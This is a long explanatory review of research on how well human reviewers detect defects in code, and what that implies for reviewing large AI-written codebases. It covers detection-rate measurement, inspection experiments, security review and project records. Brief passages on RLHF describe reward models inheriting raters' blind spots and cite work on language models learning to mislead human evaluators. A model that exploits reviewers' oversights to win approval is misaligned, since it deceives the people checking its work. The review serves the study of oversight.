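# Human ability to find defects in large machine-generated codebases

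## What reviewers look for in code and how their success is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a piece of code and judges whether to accept it. The reviewer may also run the code. The formal version dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan of IBM set out a procedure called inspection. The online textbook chapter *Modern Code Review* describes how three to six developers met in a conference room with printouts, took fixed roles and went through the program line by line. Most teams have since dropped the meeting. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) describes a lighter form, in which often only two people take part and they communicate through software.

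Language models now write a growing share of the code that goes through review. Some work as coding agents, which edit files, run programs and submit changes with little step-by-step direction, and an agent can produce a program's entire codebase. People still check much of this code. AI developers also use human judgements of code to train the models that write it, so a fault that reviewers miss can both end up in the program and teach a model that faulty code earns approval.

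### Defects and maintainability problems

A defect is a fault in code that makes the program behave wrongly or insecurely. The Python function below adapts an example from MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The function is meant to delete a file only if it is inside one permitted folder.

```python
def delete_file(path):
    if path.startswith("/safe_dir/"):
        os.remove(path)
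```

The function checks whether the path starts with the folder's name. It correctly deletes `/safe_dir/notes.txt` and leaves `/etc/passwd` alone. But two dots in a file path mean "go up one folder", so an attacker can send `/safe_dir/../important.dat`. This path passes the check, but the operating system resolves it to `/important.dat`, which is outside the folder, and deletes a file that the author meant to protect. The fix is to work out the path's final location before comparing it with the folder.

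Even that repair can go wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, shows a similar check that ChatGPT wrote for a folder called `/safedir`. An attacker could get past it with a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, or with a folder whose name begins the same way, such as `/safedir_old`. Neither flaw is obvious at a glance, so a reviewer has to think of an input that the author did not.

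Now suppose the function worked, but its author had named it `f2` and pasted copies of it into five files. The program would delete the right files and no others, but the next developer to change the rule would have to find all five copies. This is a maintainability problem, a fault that only makes code harder to change. Researchers often call such faults "evolvability defects" and faults in behaviour "functional defects", as does *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a recent benchmark for code review. Code can have one kind of defect without the other. Of 483 results from AI coding tools in *Needle in the Repo* (2026), 13.3% passed the functional tests but failed a maintainability check.

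The distinction matters because most of what reviewers report concerns maintainability. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 findings from nine industrial and 23 student reviews, and 75% of the findings did not affect the software's visible behavior. Beller and colleagues found the same 75:25 split in more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review in two open-source projects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) offers a reason that may explain part of the split, which is that reviewers can often comment on names or documentation from the changed lines alone, but to find a functional defect they must understand the whole change and how it behaves. However, these shares describe only what reviewers reported. A reviewer equally good at finding both kinds of problem would produce the same split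 if the code contained three times as many maintainability problems as functional defects.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius found that some count only problems that make a program fail when it runs, some count any incorrect code, and others count every departure from quality. They used the broadest definition in their own study. On their data, it gives about four times as many defects as counting only functional ones.

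### What a reviewer does with a pull request

A pull request is a set of changes to a codebase that the author submits for review before merging them. The reviewer usually sees a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and the author's description of what the changes are for. On GitHub, the largest code host, the reviewer can then comment, approve or request changes (GitHub, *Pull request reviews*).

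Google has published a fuller account of its review procedure. The author uploads a change, and automated tools may comment on it before one or more reviewers read the diff and add their comments. The author then revises the code, replies to the comments and uploads a new version. This repeats until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". One such mark is enough by default, but someone responsible for that part of the codebase and someone qualified in the programming language must also agree. One person often fills all these roles.

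An approval of this kind means that the code does what its author says and that another engineer can understand it, not that it is free of defects. Google encourages its engineers to approve a change that improves the codebase even if it isn't perfect, treats review as one of several safeguards, and considers comprehensible code a more important benefit of review than correctness. Microsoft's developers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* found that their reviews were less about defects than people expected. An approval in a working project is therefore weaker evidence about defects than a verdict in an experiment where participants only had to decide whether the code was correct.

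### Detection rates, false alarms and wrong approvals

A reviewer might file six reports on a pull request that contains ten defects. Four of the reports point to real defects, and two describe faults that aren't there.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 4 found ÷ 10 present | 40% |
| Defects missed | 10 present − 4 found | 6 |
| False alarms | 6 reports − 4 correct reports | 2 |
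| Share of reports that are false alarms | 2 ÷ 6 | 33% |

The detection rate is the share of existing defects that a reviewer finds. A false alarm is a report of a defect that does not exist, or the rejection of sound code. Neither measure is very informative alone, because a reviewer could reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging every line, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

A wrong approval is the acceptance of defective code. Suppose a program has ten defects and the reviewer reports four. If the author repairs those four and the reviewer then approves the program, six defects enter the codebase and the approval is wrong, although the reviewer did useful work. A single verdict can also make the same reviewer look strict or careless, depending on how many defects the program has. If the reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing each defect, independently of the others, the chance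 of missing all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%, while the chance of missing a lone defect is 60%.

"False positive" has different meanings in different studies. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), it means an incorrect output that a person judges correct. In research on inspections, it usually means a reported defect that does not exist. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite a study by Siy and Votta in which 22% of inspection findings were false positives in this second sense, 60% were evolvability defects and 18% were functional defects.

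Many industrial reports instead give the number of defects found per thousand lines. That figure is not a detection rate, because it doesn't account for the defects that remain. Two teams that each find four defects in a thousand lines report the same figure, but if the first team's code held five defects and the second's held twenty, their detection rates are 80% and 20%. A fall in the figure is also ambiguous, since it can mean worse reviewing or better code.

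The same gap weakens some common advice about pull request size. *Modern Code Review* cites a finding from 212,687 pull requests that 66% to 75% of all detected defects were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines, and uses it to support the rule that reviewers find defects less reliably in anything longer. The rule may well be right, but the finding covers only detected defects. Without the number that reviewers missed at each size, it cannot show where their detection rate drops.

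### How researchers learn what reviewers missed

The worked example assumed that the code was known to contain ten defects. In practice, the number of defects is hard to determine, and researchers use three main methods to do it.

Researchers can measure detection by adding defects to code on purpose, which is called seeding. This gives them control over the defects. *First Come First Served* (2022) tested whether a defect's position in a change affects its discovery by showing reviewers two known defects and counting how many reviewers found neither, one or both. However, the result depends on which defects are seeded. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) took its types of issue from a catalogue of what reviewers had found in the past, and 78% of the issues it added to Java programs concerned evolvability. A detection rate over that mixture reflects how well reviewers find untidy code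 more than how well they find wrong behaviour. Such a catalogue also probably underrepresents the defects that reviewers habitually overlook.

McAleese and colleagues used two sets of bugs in code written by ChatGPT. For the first, they paid contractors to add subtle bugs and verify that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The second contained the model's own errors that human raters had already caught. The added bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average than those in the second set, which were easier to spot than the model's ordinary errors because a person had already found each one. A detection rate on either set would therefore be a poor estimate of how often reviewers find the model's ordinary errors.

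Another way to measure reviewers' success is to trace defects found later back to the reviews where they were missed. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, did this for Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They took 239 security defects that had escaped review, identified the lines changed by later fixes, and searched the project's history for the changes that had introduced the defects. They found 374 such changes that reviewers had approved. Separately, they searched review comments for security terms and confirmed 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect.

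The proportion of defects caught in this sample, 516 of 890 (58%), is not a detection rate, because the caught defects came from a keyword search and the missed ones from a bug tracker. Each source leaves out an unknown number of defects, and neither includes those that nobody has discovered. The design does let Paul and colleagues compare the circumstances of successful and failed reviews, which was their purpose.

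Waiting for vulnerabilities to surface also takes years. GitHub's security report *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) put the typical time before a vulnerability is disclosed at 218 weeks, or about 4.2 years, but warned that its method probably overstates the period. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) measured a median of 4.18 years between the introduction and repair of vulnerabilities in three cryptographic libraries, and treats this as a lower bound because it excludes undiscovered vulnerabilities. Code that agents wrote in 2025 or 2026 is younger than that, so a small number of known vulnerabilities in it is weak evidence that reviewers caught the rest.

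The remaining method is to check every item against a thorough reference, such as a large set of tests or the verdict of experts with no time limit. Wen and colleagues used programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed them all. They could then compare each human verdict with the test result and count both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. This method suits small problems with an exact specification. For larger work, the reference usually has to come from experts with no time limit, whom Wen and colleagues call too expensive for large-scale use.

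A reference can also be incomplete. The file-deletion function above would pass a thousand tests if none of them contained two dots. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) scores AI reviewers on 265 tasks that each contain a known vulnerability. It cautions that a report matching no known vulnerability may still be right, because the reference does not list every vulnerability in a change. An incomplete list can therefore be used to measure the detection rate for the defects on it, but it can make false alarms look more common than they are. Seeded experiments have the same problem if the original code already had defects.

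### How human ratings become rewards

Training by reinforcement adjusts a model so that it earns more of a number called the reward. In the simplest arrangement, a person scores each output and the score is the reward, but training uses a great many outputs, and a person would have to score every one. Most developers therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model predicts the raters' scores. McAleese and colleagues describe the usual steps: sample several outputs for the same task, have contractors rate them, train a "reward model" to predict the ratings, and then adjust the main model to raise the predicted rating. Because the reward model learns from the raters' verdicts, it also learns their oversights, as Wen and colleagues stress. For code, much of the reward now comes from running the program against automated tests. People still write or validate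 those tests, so human error comes in through what the tests leave out. Wen and colleagues lacked enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how their human evaluators checked code by giving full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The flawed deletion function would also earn full reward if its two tests were simple ones, one with a file inside the permitted folder and one with a file outside it.

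Most of the older measurements come from code that people wrote, in amounts that a reviewer could read in a sitting or two. The detection rate may not hold when code arrives faster, in larger units and from a machine. When code arrives faster, reviewers have less time for each line unless their number grows too. In a larger unit, the line that makes a check unsafe may be many files away from the check. A machine may also make mistakes that reviewers have not learned to expect. It may also make fewer of the mistakes they know well, so the detection rate could fall even as the code improved.

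## Controlled experiments on code written by people

Researchers who know every defect in a program can measure what share of the defects people find. They have mostly done this with programs of a few hundred lines. In one experiment from the 1980s and another from around 2000, people found between half and two thirds of the defects on average, though results varied widely between people and between defects.

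### Reading code compared with running it

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked 74 people to look for defects using code reading, functional testing and structural testing. Later work usually cites the 1987 journal version. Code readers followed a strict procedure in which they worked out what each small part of the program did, built up a description of the whole and compared it with the specification. Functional testers, who never saw the code, chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and looked for wrong results. Structural testers chose inputs that would execute every statement in the code, and received the specification only afterwards, to check the results.

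The participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who had ten years of experience on average. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 defects in total, some made by the original programmers and others added by the researchers. Each person used all three methods, each on a different program, so a strong programmer or an easy program could not favour one method. Each program took them 3.3 hours on average, though one attempt lasted half an hour and another 14 hours.

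Code readers found 54% of the defects on average, functional testers about 55% and structural testers 41%. Among the professionals, reading did best, with a detection rate 16 percentage points above the average for the two kinds of testing. This surprised them, since most had relied on functional testing at work and thought it the most effective method. Among the students, reading and functional testing tied in one group, and no method stood out in the other. Basili and Selby also cite two experiments from the 1970s with different results, one by Myers that found no difference in effectiveness and one by Hetzel in which reading did worse. On programs of this size, careful reading probably finds about as many defects as running the code, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim for either method.

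The two approaches were better at catching different kinds of defects. Functional testers found about two thirds of the control defects, where the program takes a wrong branch, while readers found about 43%. Readers found about 47% of the interface defects, where part of a program is based on a wrong assumption about something outside that part, while functional testers found about 31%.

Running the program did not stop the testers from overlooking defects. Their inputs made 68% of the defects visible in its output, but they noticed only 70% of those.

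The professionals also overestimated their success, believing they had found 75% of the defects when they had found 50%. Code readers' estimates correlated strongly with their results (0.79), whereas functional testers' estimates had no relation to what they had found. Across all participants, years of professional experience correlated only weakly with the number of defects found (0.22).

An average of 50% also conceals large differences between programs. Dividing the mean number of defects that the professionals found, over all three methods, by the number present gives these rates:

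| Program | Lines | Defects present | Mean number found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-handling routines | 147 | 7 | 5.22 | 75% |
| Text formatter | 169 | 9 | 4.19 | 47% |
| Database of references | 365 | 12 | 3.41 | 28% |

The longest program has the lowest rate, as one would expect if length makes review harder, but three programs are too few to establish that, and their defects also differed. At least four of the seven defects in the list-handling routines come from a single confusion about how the program stores a list's length, so someone who spots one has a good chance of finding the others. The database program's defects were more varied, and several were missing checks.

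### One, two or four reviewers

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested how much inspections gain from having more reviewers. The experiment ran on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where a team was writing a compiler for telephone-switching software. Over 18 months the project held 88 inspections of pieces of code that averaged about 300 lines. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and sent some of the code to two separate teams of reviewers. Reviewers first read the code alone, usually no more than 300 lines in at most two hours, and then met the author to go through it.

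Nobody knew how many defects the new code contained, so the experiment gives no detection rate. Random assignment should have given each size of team code that was about equally defective, so team sizes can still be compared fairly by the number of defects found per thousand lines. Single reviewers found fewer defects than pairs, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two individuals working separately found as many as a pair, and two pairs working separately found as many as a team of four.

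The samples were small. Only seven inspections used a single reviewer, because the project dropped that arrangement once it looked ineffective, and 13 used a team of four. Of the issues reviewers recorded before the meeting, only 13% were real defects and about half were false alarms.

### How reviewers' finds combine

A simple formula gives a benchmark for these results. Suppose that each reviewer has a probability p of finding any given defect, independently of the others. One reviewer misses the defect with probability 1 − p, so k reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. Together they find this share of the defects:

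1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.3, one reviewer finds 30% of the defects, two find 51%, three find 66% and four find 76%. The gains shrink because each new reviewer finds only 30% of the defects the others missed, and finding more than 95% takes nine reviewers.

By this formula, a team of four should find about 50% more defects than a pair. Porter and colleagues saw no gain. They note that teams of four rejected more of their members' reports at the meeting, and suspect that some of those reports were correct. With only 13 inspections, chance may also have hidden a real improvement.

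They also found that the median overlap between reviewers' finds was zero, meaning that in a typical inspection no two people had found the same defect while reading alone. A typical inspection turned up only three or four defects, and about 30% of all finds came from the meeting itself, which leaves two or three from individual reading. Two independent reviewers with p = 0.3 would have only 18% of their combined finds in common, so with two or three defects the most likely overlap is zero. The zero median therefore doesn't show that reviewers complement each other unusually well.

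The formula also assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each defect in one half and no chance of finding those in the other half, perhaps because no reviewer has met that kind of mistake before. A single reviewer still finds 30% of all defects on average, but additional reviewers mostly find the same easy ones again. Two find 42% instead of 51%, four find 49% instead of 76%, and no number of reviewers can find more than 50%.

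Real reviewers do share blind spots of this sort. Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, recorded which defects each of 41 third-year computing students at the University of Strathclyde found in about 200 lines of Java. The students worked alone, on paper and under exam conditions, for up to two hours. They had built their own versions of the system, a library program, but had not seen the part they reviewed. Dunsmore prepared two versions of the code with ten defects each, and gave one to a group of 18 students and the other to a group of 23. The groups found 6.3 and 6.7 defects on average.

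In the group of 18, every student found two of the defects, but only six found another, a misplaced call to a routine. None of the 41 people in the two groups found a loop that deleted items from a list while stepping through it, which is a well-known programming mistake. Such a loop can skip items, because deleting the third item moves the fourth into its place and the loop then goes on to position four.

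That group's results can be used to work out how teams would have done. The middle column below applies the formula with the group's average of 63% for every defect. The right-hand column uses the share of students who found each defect as the chance of finding it, then adds up the results.

| Number of reviewers | All defects equally easy | Actual difficulty of each defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
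| 2 | 86% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% |
| Any number | 100% | 90% |

The simple formula predicts that four reviewers will together miss 2% of the defects, while the more realistic calculation predicts 14%. Even the 14% figure is optimistic, because it assumes that two people who look at the same defect succeed or fail independently.

Blind spots also distort estimates of how many defects remain. One technique, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between two reviewers' findings. If each finds six defects and three are the same, each has found half of the other's defects. This suggests that each found half of the total, which would be 12. Porter and colleagues considered the technique and rejected it, partly because their reviewers often found no defects in common. On Dunsmore's code, where the findings overlapped heavily, it would have given too low an estimate. Two typical students from the group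 of 18 would find 6.3 defects each and share 4.9, which gives a total of about eight when there were ten. A defect that nobody can see never appears in the overlap, so the estimate can be too low even when reviewers agree closely.

### Whether reviewers tire after an hour

Guides to code review often advise stopping after about an hour. O'Reilly's *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, an extract from the book *Making Software*, gives the usual evidence under the label "focus fatigue". Reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes at first, but the rate drops suddenly at around 60 minutes. The extract cites work that Dunsmore published in 2000, probably the same experiment with 41 students.

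In the original results, the students found about six defects each in the first hour and, on average, only 0.5 more after that. But Dunsmore does not attribute this drop to fatigue, and his other results suggest at least three other explanations.

Many students probably stopped searching during the second hour, since the average inspection lasted 77 minutes in one group and 80 in the other. The remaining defects were also the hard ones. After an hour, a typical student had about four left, including the loop defect that nobody found. Most students read the code from top to bottom, and several of the best found all their defects on the first pass. By the second hour, others were rereading code.

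The time individual students took fits this account. Those who found eight or nine defects spent 71 minutes on average, while those who found two to four spent 89. Most of the students who took a long time were struggling from the start.

An experiment to isolate fatigue would have to give tired reviewers new code with defects of the same difficulty, and compare them with rested reviewers of that code. Dunsmore had a different aim and didn't do this. His curve is therefore weak evidence that reviewers tire after an hour, though they may well do so, as people do at most demanding tasks. It better supports the narrower conclusion that a second hour on the same 200 lines adds little. The related advice about how many lines to read per hour rests mainly on company records.

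### Unfamiliar and scattered code

Dunsmore wanted to find out what makes some defects hard to see. Programmers split modern programs into many small units that call one another, so the information needed to understand one line is often elsewhere. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood call a defect "delocalised" when a reviewer has to combine information from several places to recognise it.

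Nine of the 20 defects in the two versions of the library code depended on information from outside the 200 lines under review. On average, 51% of the students found each of these defects, compared with 76% for the other 11. The nine include a loop that nobody found, which is counted twice because it appears in both versions. Counting it once raises the 51% to 57%, still clearly below 76%. The students could have looked up the outside information, so the difficulty was knowing that they needed it.

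Three of the nine defects were nevertheless easy to find. Two contradicted both a diagram the students had and what anyone would expect of a library, and the students could find the third by making reasonable assumptions about the code. Knowing what a program is supposed to do can therefore make up for not having read all of it. The students knew this because they had spent weeks building the same system. A reviewer new to a codebase knows less about what it is supposed to do, and would probably find fewer of the scattered defects than the students did.

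*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) tested whether delocalised defects are hard to find partly because people can keep only so much code in mind at once. The 50 participants, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small and two larger changes to an open-source program, to which the researchers had added defects. People with a larger working memory were moderately better at finding delocalised defects, but barely better at finding others. Reviewers were also more effective on the small change than on the larger ones.

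The same experiment varied the order in which reviewers saw the parts of a change. If memory is the main limit on reviewers, putting related parts next to each other should help, because reviewers then have less to remember between them. The results were too uncertain to show whether it does, so the case for reordering is still only theoretical.

Other experiments have tried to change how people read. In *Further investigations into the development and evaluation of reading techniques*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2002) compared three methods they had designed for scattered code: using a checklist, writing a summary of what each piece of code does, and following a typical task through the program. Reviewers with the checklist found the most defects. Eye-tracking studies also suggest that getting an overview first helps. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a summary of research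 in the area, describes experiments in which people who spent longer on a first scan of the code found defects more efficiently, but this is a correlation, and better reviewers may simply spend longer scanning. It is also hard to see how anyone could start with such a scan when a program is too long to read through once.

### Security defects

Security defects are also hard to find because the program usually behaves correctly until someone attacks it. The file-deletion function with the unsafe path check works for every ordinary file name, so a reviewer who checks only whether the code does what its author intended will approve it.

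For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with known vulnerabilities. None found every vulnerability, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist. Differences in detection rate may therefore partly reflect how willing developers were to report a suspected vulnerability, not only how skilled they were.

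Reviewers can miss a vulnerability because they aren't looking for one or because they don't recognise it. Braz and colleagues separated these causes in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021). They gave 146 people, most of them with at least three years of professional experience, code that failed to check its input properly. The researchers told those who missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again. Many then found it, so their problem had been attention, but 60 of the 146 participants (41%) still could not. Participants did better when the code made a possible attack visible.

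*Less Is More* (2022), a second experiment by the same group, tested the effect of instructions given before the review. Of its 150 participants, those asked to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability as those given an ordinary request for a review. Adding a security checklist brought no significant improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the vulnerabilities in that change. Dunsmore's result favoured checklists, but Dunsmore and colleagues compared a checklist with other methods of reading, whereas Braz and colleagues added one for people who already knew what to look for.

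This effect is so large that quoting a single detection rate for security defects is risky. The same people reading the same code can find many of these defects or few depending on one sentence in the instructions, and everyday review requests seldom include that sentence.

### From a few hundred lines to a whole codebase

These experiments provide the strongest evidence when they compare conditions. If reviewers randomly assigned to receive a prompt about security find far more defects than reviewers who don't receive one, the prompt is very likely the cause. There is no obvious reason this effect would be limited to short programs.

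The detection rates generalize much less well, because they depend on which defects the researchers used. This is true even when the defects are not seeded. In Basili and Selby's experiment, all the defects in the list-handling routines and the database program were mistakes the programmers had made, and the professionals found 75% of them in one program and 28% in the other. Using natural defects avoids the suspicion that the researchers invented unrealistic ones, but a handful of programs is too small a sample to give a typical rate.

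The participants also knew that they were being tested on finding defects. A developer reviewing a colleague's pull request at work may expect the code to be sound, and has other work waiting. Braz and colleagues' results suggest that such expectations strongly affect whether reviewers find defects.

Of the differences between these experiments and the review of a large codebase, size is the hardest to account for. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood report in *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems* that the pace in their three studies was about 100 lines an hour. At that speed, one person would need 1,000 hours to read 100,000 lines, or about half a year of full-time work. The inspections at Lucent took a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines, including meetings and all reviewers, or 2,200 person-hours for 100,000 lines. Few reviewers of a large program will have that much time,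 so they have to choose which parts to read and which to trust. None of these experiments measured how well people make that choice, because the participants had time to read everything.

A detection rate of a half to two thirds is therefore probably optimistic for someone who reviews a large codebase alone in limited time. A reviewer who reads a fifth of the code and finds 60% of the defects there has found 12% of the total, if the defects are spread evenly. Knowing where to look, running automated tests, and dividing the code among colleagues would all raise that figure. Defects that involve several parts of the code would lower it, because the information needed to recognize one may be in the four fifths that the reviewer didn't read.

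## Records of code review in working projects before AI

Project records show how developers review real changes alongside their other work, which the experiments could not show. Nobody knows how many defects those changes contained, so most studies of project records count the defects reported per line or the bugs found later.

### The size and speed limits from Cisco

Many guides recommend that reviewers read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, and stop after about an hour. The usual source for these limits is a study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006. SmartBear published the study and sells the review software that Cisco's developers used. In AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear reports that for ten months, 50 developers of a teleconferencing product reviewed every change. The software logged the lines, hours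 and defects in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines.

Conley read the full account of the study and describes its method in more detail in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. SmartBear considered the defect counts in its database unreliable, so it picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects from the reviewers' discussions. It counted any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so correcting a comment counted as much as fixing a crash. Reviewers found an average of 32 such defects per thousand lines, and 61% of the reviews found none.

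SmartBear measured a review's effectiveness by the number of defects found per thousand lines. This number was highest in reviews of fewer than 200 lines and fell as reviews got longer. It was above average for reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour, and below average in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour.

The article derives the one-hour limit from its other two limits, which are 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour. The one-hour limit doesn't follow from them, because someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour takes two hours and stays within both. Conley reports that the full account also describes a sharp drop in defects found after about an hour, but such a drop can occur without fatigue, as in Dunsmore's experiment.

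The limits on size and speed are based on defects found per line, which does not measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. Large changes may have fewer defects per line to begin with, because they often include code that the author moved, renamed or copied from elsewhere. The invented figures below compare a 200-line change with a 1,000-line change in which 800 lines are moved code.

| | Small change | Large change |
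|---|---|---|
| Lines | 200 | 1,000 |
| Defects present | 8 | 10 |
| Defects found | 4 | 6 |
| Found per thousand lines | 20 | 6 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 60% |

The reviewer found a larger share of the defects in the large change than in the smaller one, but by SmartBear's measure the review of the large change was less than a third as effective.

The figures for speed are open to the same doubt. Conley reports that the number of defects found per hour hardly varied with the size of the review, and SmartBear tells teams to expect about 15. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour will report 75 per thousand lines at 200 lines an hour, but only 15 per thousand at 1,000 lines an hour. Fast reviewers may be missing defects that slower reviewers would find. But reviewers also choose their speed, and they have good reason to slow down for code that looks risky. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen,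 told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that when a team knows code is risky, it reviews with extra care and reports "every little thing". Slow reviews would then yield more defects per line partly because people review risky code slowly.

In about 15% of the reviews SmartBear studied, the author had annotated the change before anyone else read it, and reviewers found very few defects in these. SmartBear recognised that either the authors had caught their own mistakes while annotating, or the annotations had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. It read 300 of the annotated reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and looking at other parts of the code, and decided that the authors had caught their mistakes. Conley finds the second explanation more convincing. Nobody counted the defects left in the code, which would have shown which explanation was right.

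Bitpipe's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a listing for a white paper, makes a stronger claim for the limits, crediting the Cisco study with showing that reviews within them have a "70-90% yield". The same gap undermines this claim, because yield is the share of defects that reviewers find, which can't be calculated from records of only the defects they found. The Cisco data give little reason to set the limit at 400 lines rather than 200 or 800, though small, slow reviews may well be better.

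### Review speed and the share of defects found

Better evidence on speed comes from developers who logged their own mistakes. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs, from people using the Personal Software Process. In this process, a developer writes a program, reviews it alone and then tests it, recording the time each step takes and every defect found. The detection rate can then be calculated as the share of recorded defects that were found in review rather than later.

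Review speed significantly affected the share of defects found, even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for developers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a later study of records from courses in the same method, reports that design reviews caught 53% of design defects. This lower figure is consistent with an effect of speed, because it includes faster reviews.

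This is the best evidence from project-style records that faster reviewers miss more, but they were reviewing their own programs. An author already knows what the code is supposed to do, which should make reviewing faster, but may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. The totals also leave out any defect that never surfaced, so the true detection rates are lower. The method also counts defects generously. Its guide, quoted by Mäntylä and Lassenius, tells developers to count one "every time you make a program change".

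### Bugs that passed review at Mozilla

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, requires at least one reviewer to approve each change. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues examined 28,127 approving reviews of changes that entered Mozilla's code in 2013 and concluded that 54% had missed a bug. The figure was between 54% and 56% in each of the three largest parts of the codebase.

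They identified the bugs with a procedure called SZZ, named after its inventors' initials. SZZ starts from a change that fixed a bug and finds the lines that the fix removed or replaced. It then finds the change that last touched each of those lines before the fix, and marks that change as the source of the bug unless it was made after the bug was reported. Any review that approved a marked change counts as having missed a bug.

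Some of the errors in this procedure inflate the result. When Kononenko and colleagues checked the output for 100 changes by hand, 39 of the 429 attributions of bugs (9%) were based on edits to formatting, comments or blank lines. A larger error may arise because the researchers treated every change linked to Mozilla's tracking system as a bug fix, although the system also stores feature requests and doesn't distinguish them from bug reports. If a developer rewrote ten sound lines to add a feature, the procedure could attribute a bug to whoever had written those lines.

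SZZ also overlooks many bugs that consist of missing code, because it ignores lines that a fix adds. For example, a developer could repair the file-deletion function with the unsafe path check by inserting one line that works out the file's real location before the check. Because that fix removes no lines, SZZ would not trace the bug to any earlier change. The researchers also searched for fixes only until six months after the period they studied, so a review that missed a bug would still look sound if the bug surfaced later.

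The 54% is therefore a rough figure, and the errors that inflate it may outweigh those that lower it. Earlier studies that traced bugs in a similar way estimated the share of buggy changes at 30% and 42% for older Mozilla code, and at 10% to 74% across projects. The 54% is also not the share of bugs that reviewers missed, because a review that caught most of the bugs in a change still counts as a miss.

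Kononenko and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to miss bugs when the change was larger, when they had more requests waiting, or when they had done fewer reviews before. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, then in their model doubling the number of changed lines raises the chance of a missed bug by about seven percentage points, while doubling the reviewer's queue raises it by only about one point and doubling the reviewer's experience lowers it by about one.

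Reviewers have more chances to miss a defect in a change that contains more of them, so the effect of size does not show that people review large changes less well. If code has one defect in every 50 lines and reviewers have a 50% chance of finding each one, the chance that they miss at least one is 50% for a 50-line change and 94% for a 200-line change.

The link with workload is harder to explain away in the same way, because a queue of waiting requests does not add defects to the change under review. But the link is small, and reviewers with the longest queues may also receive the most difficult changes. All the measured factors together explained only 12% to 17% of the variation in which reviews missed bugs at Mozilla. The rest was due to chance or to factors that these records don't capture.

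Reviews tended to miss fewer bugs when more people commented on a bug and its fix. But in two of the four datasets, reviews tended to miss more bugs when the reviewer commented more. The researchers suggest that reviewers comment most on changes that already worry them. If so, the number of comments partly reflects how problematic a change was and is a poor measure of how carefully someone read it.

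### Review coverage and defects after release

If review removes defects, the parts of a program that skip it should have more defects after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, tested this on four releases of three open-source systems: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. For each folder of code, they calculated the proportion of recent changes that had been reviewed. They then counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after release, and used a statistical model to allow for other causes such as the folder's size, past defects and number of occasional contributors.

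Coverage helped explain the number of defects in only two of the four releases.

| Release | Share of all changes reviewed | Coverage helped explain defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 98% | Yes |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 96% | No |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 39% | Yes |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 98% | No |

The two negative results are weak evidence that coverage doesn't matter. Both come from releases in which developers reviewed nearly everything, so there were few unreviewed changes to compare. VTK is the best test because developers left most of its changes unreviewed, and coverage did matter there.

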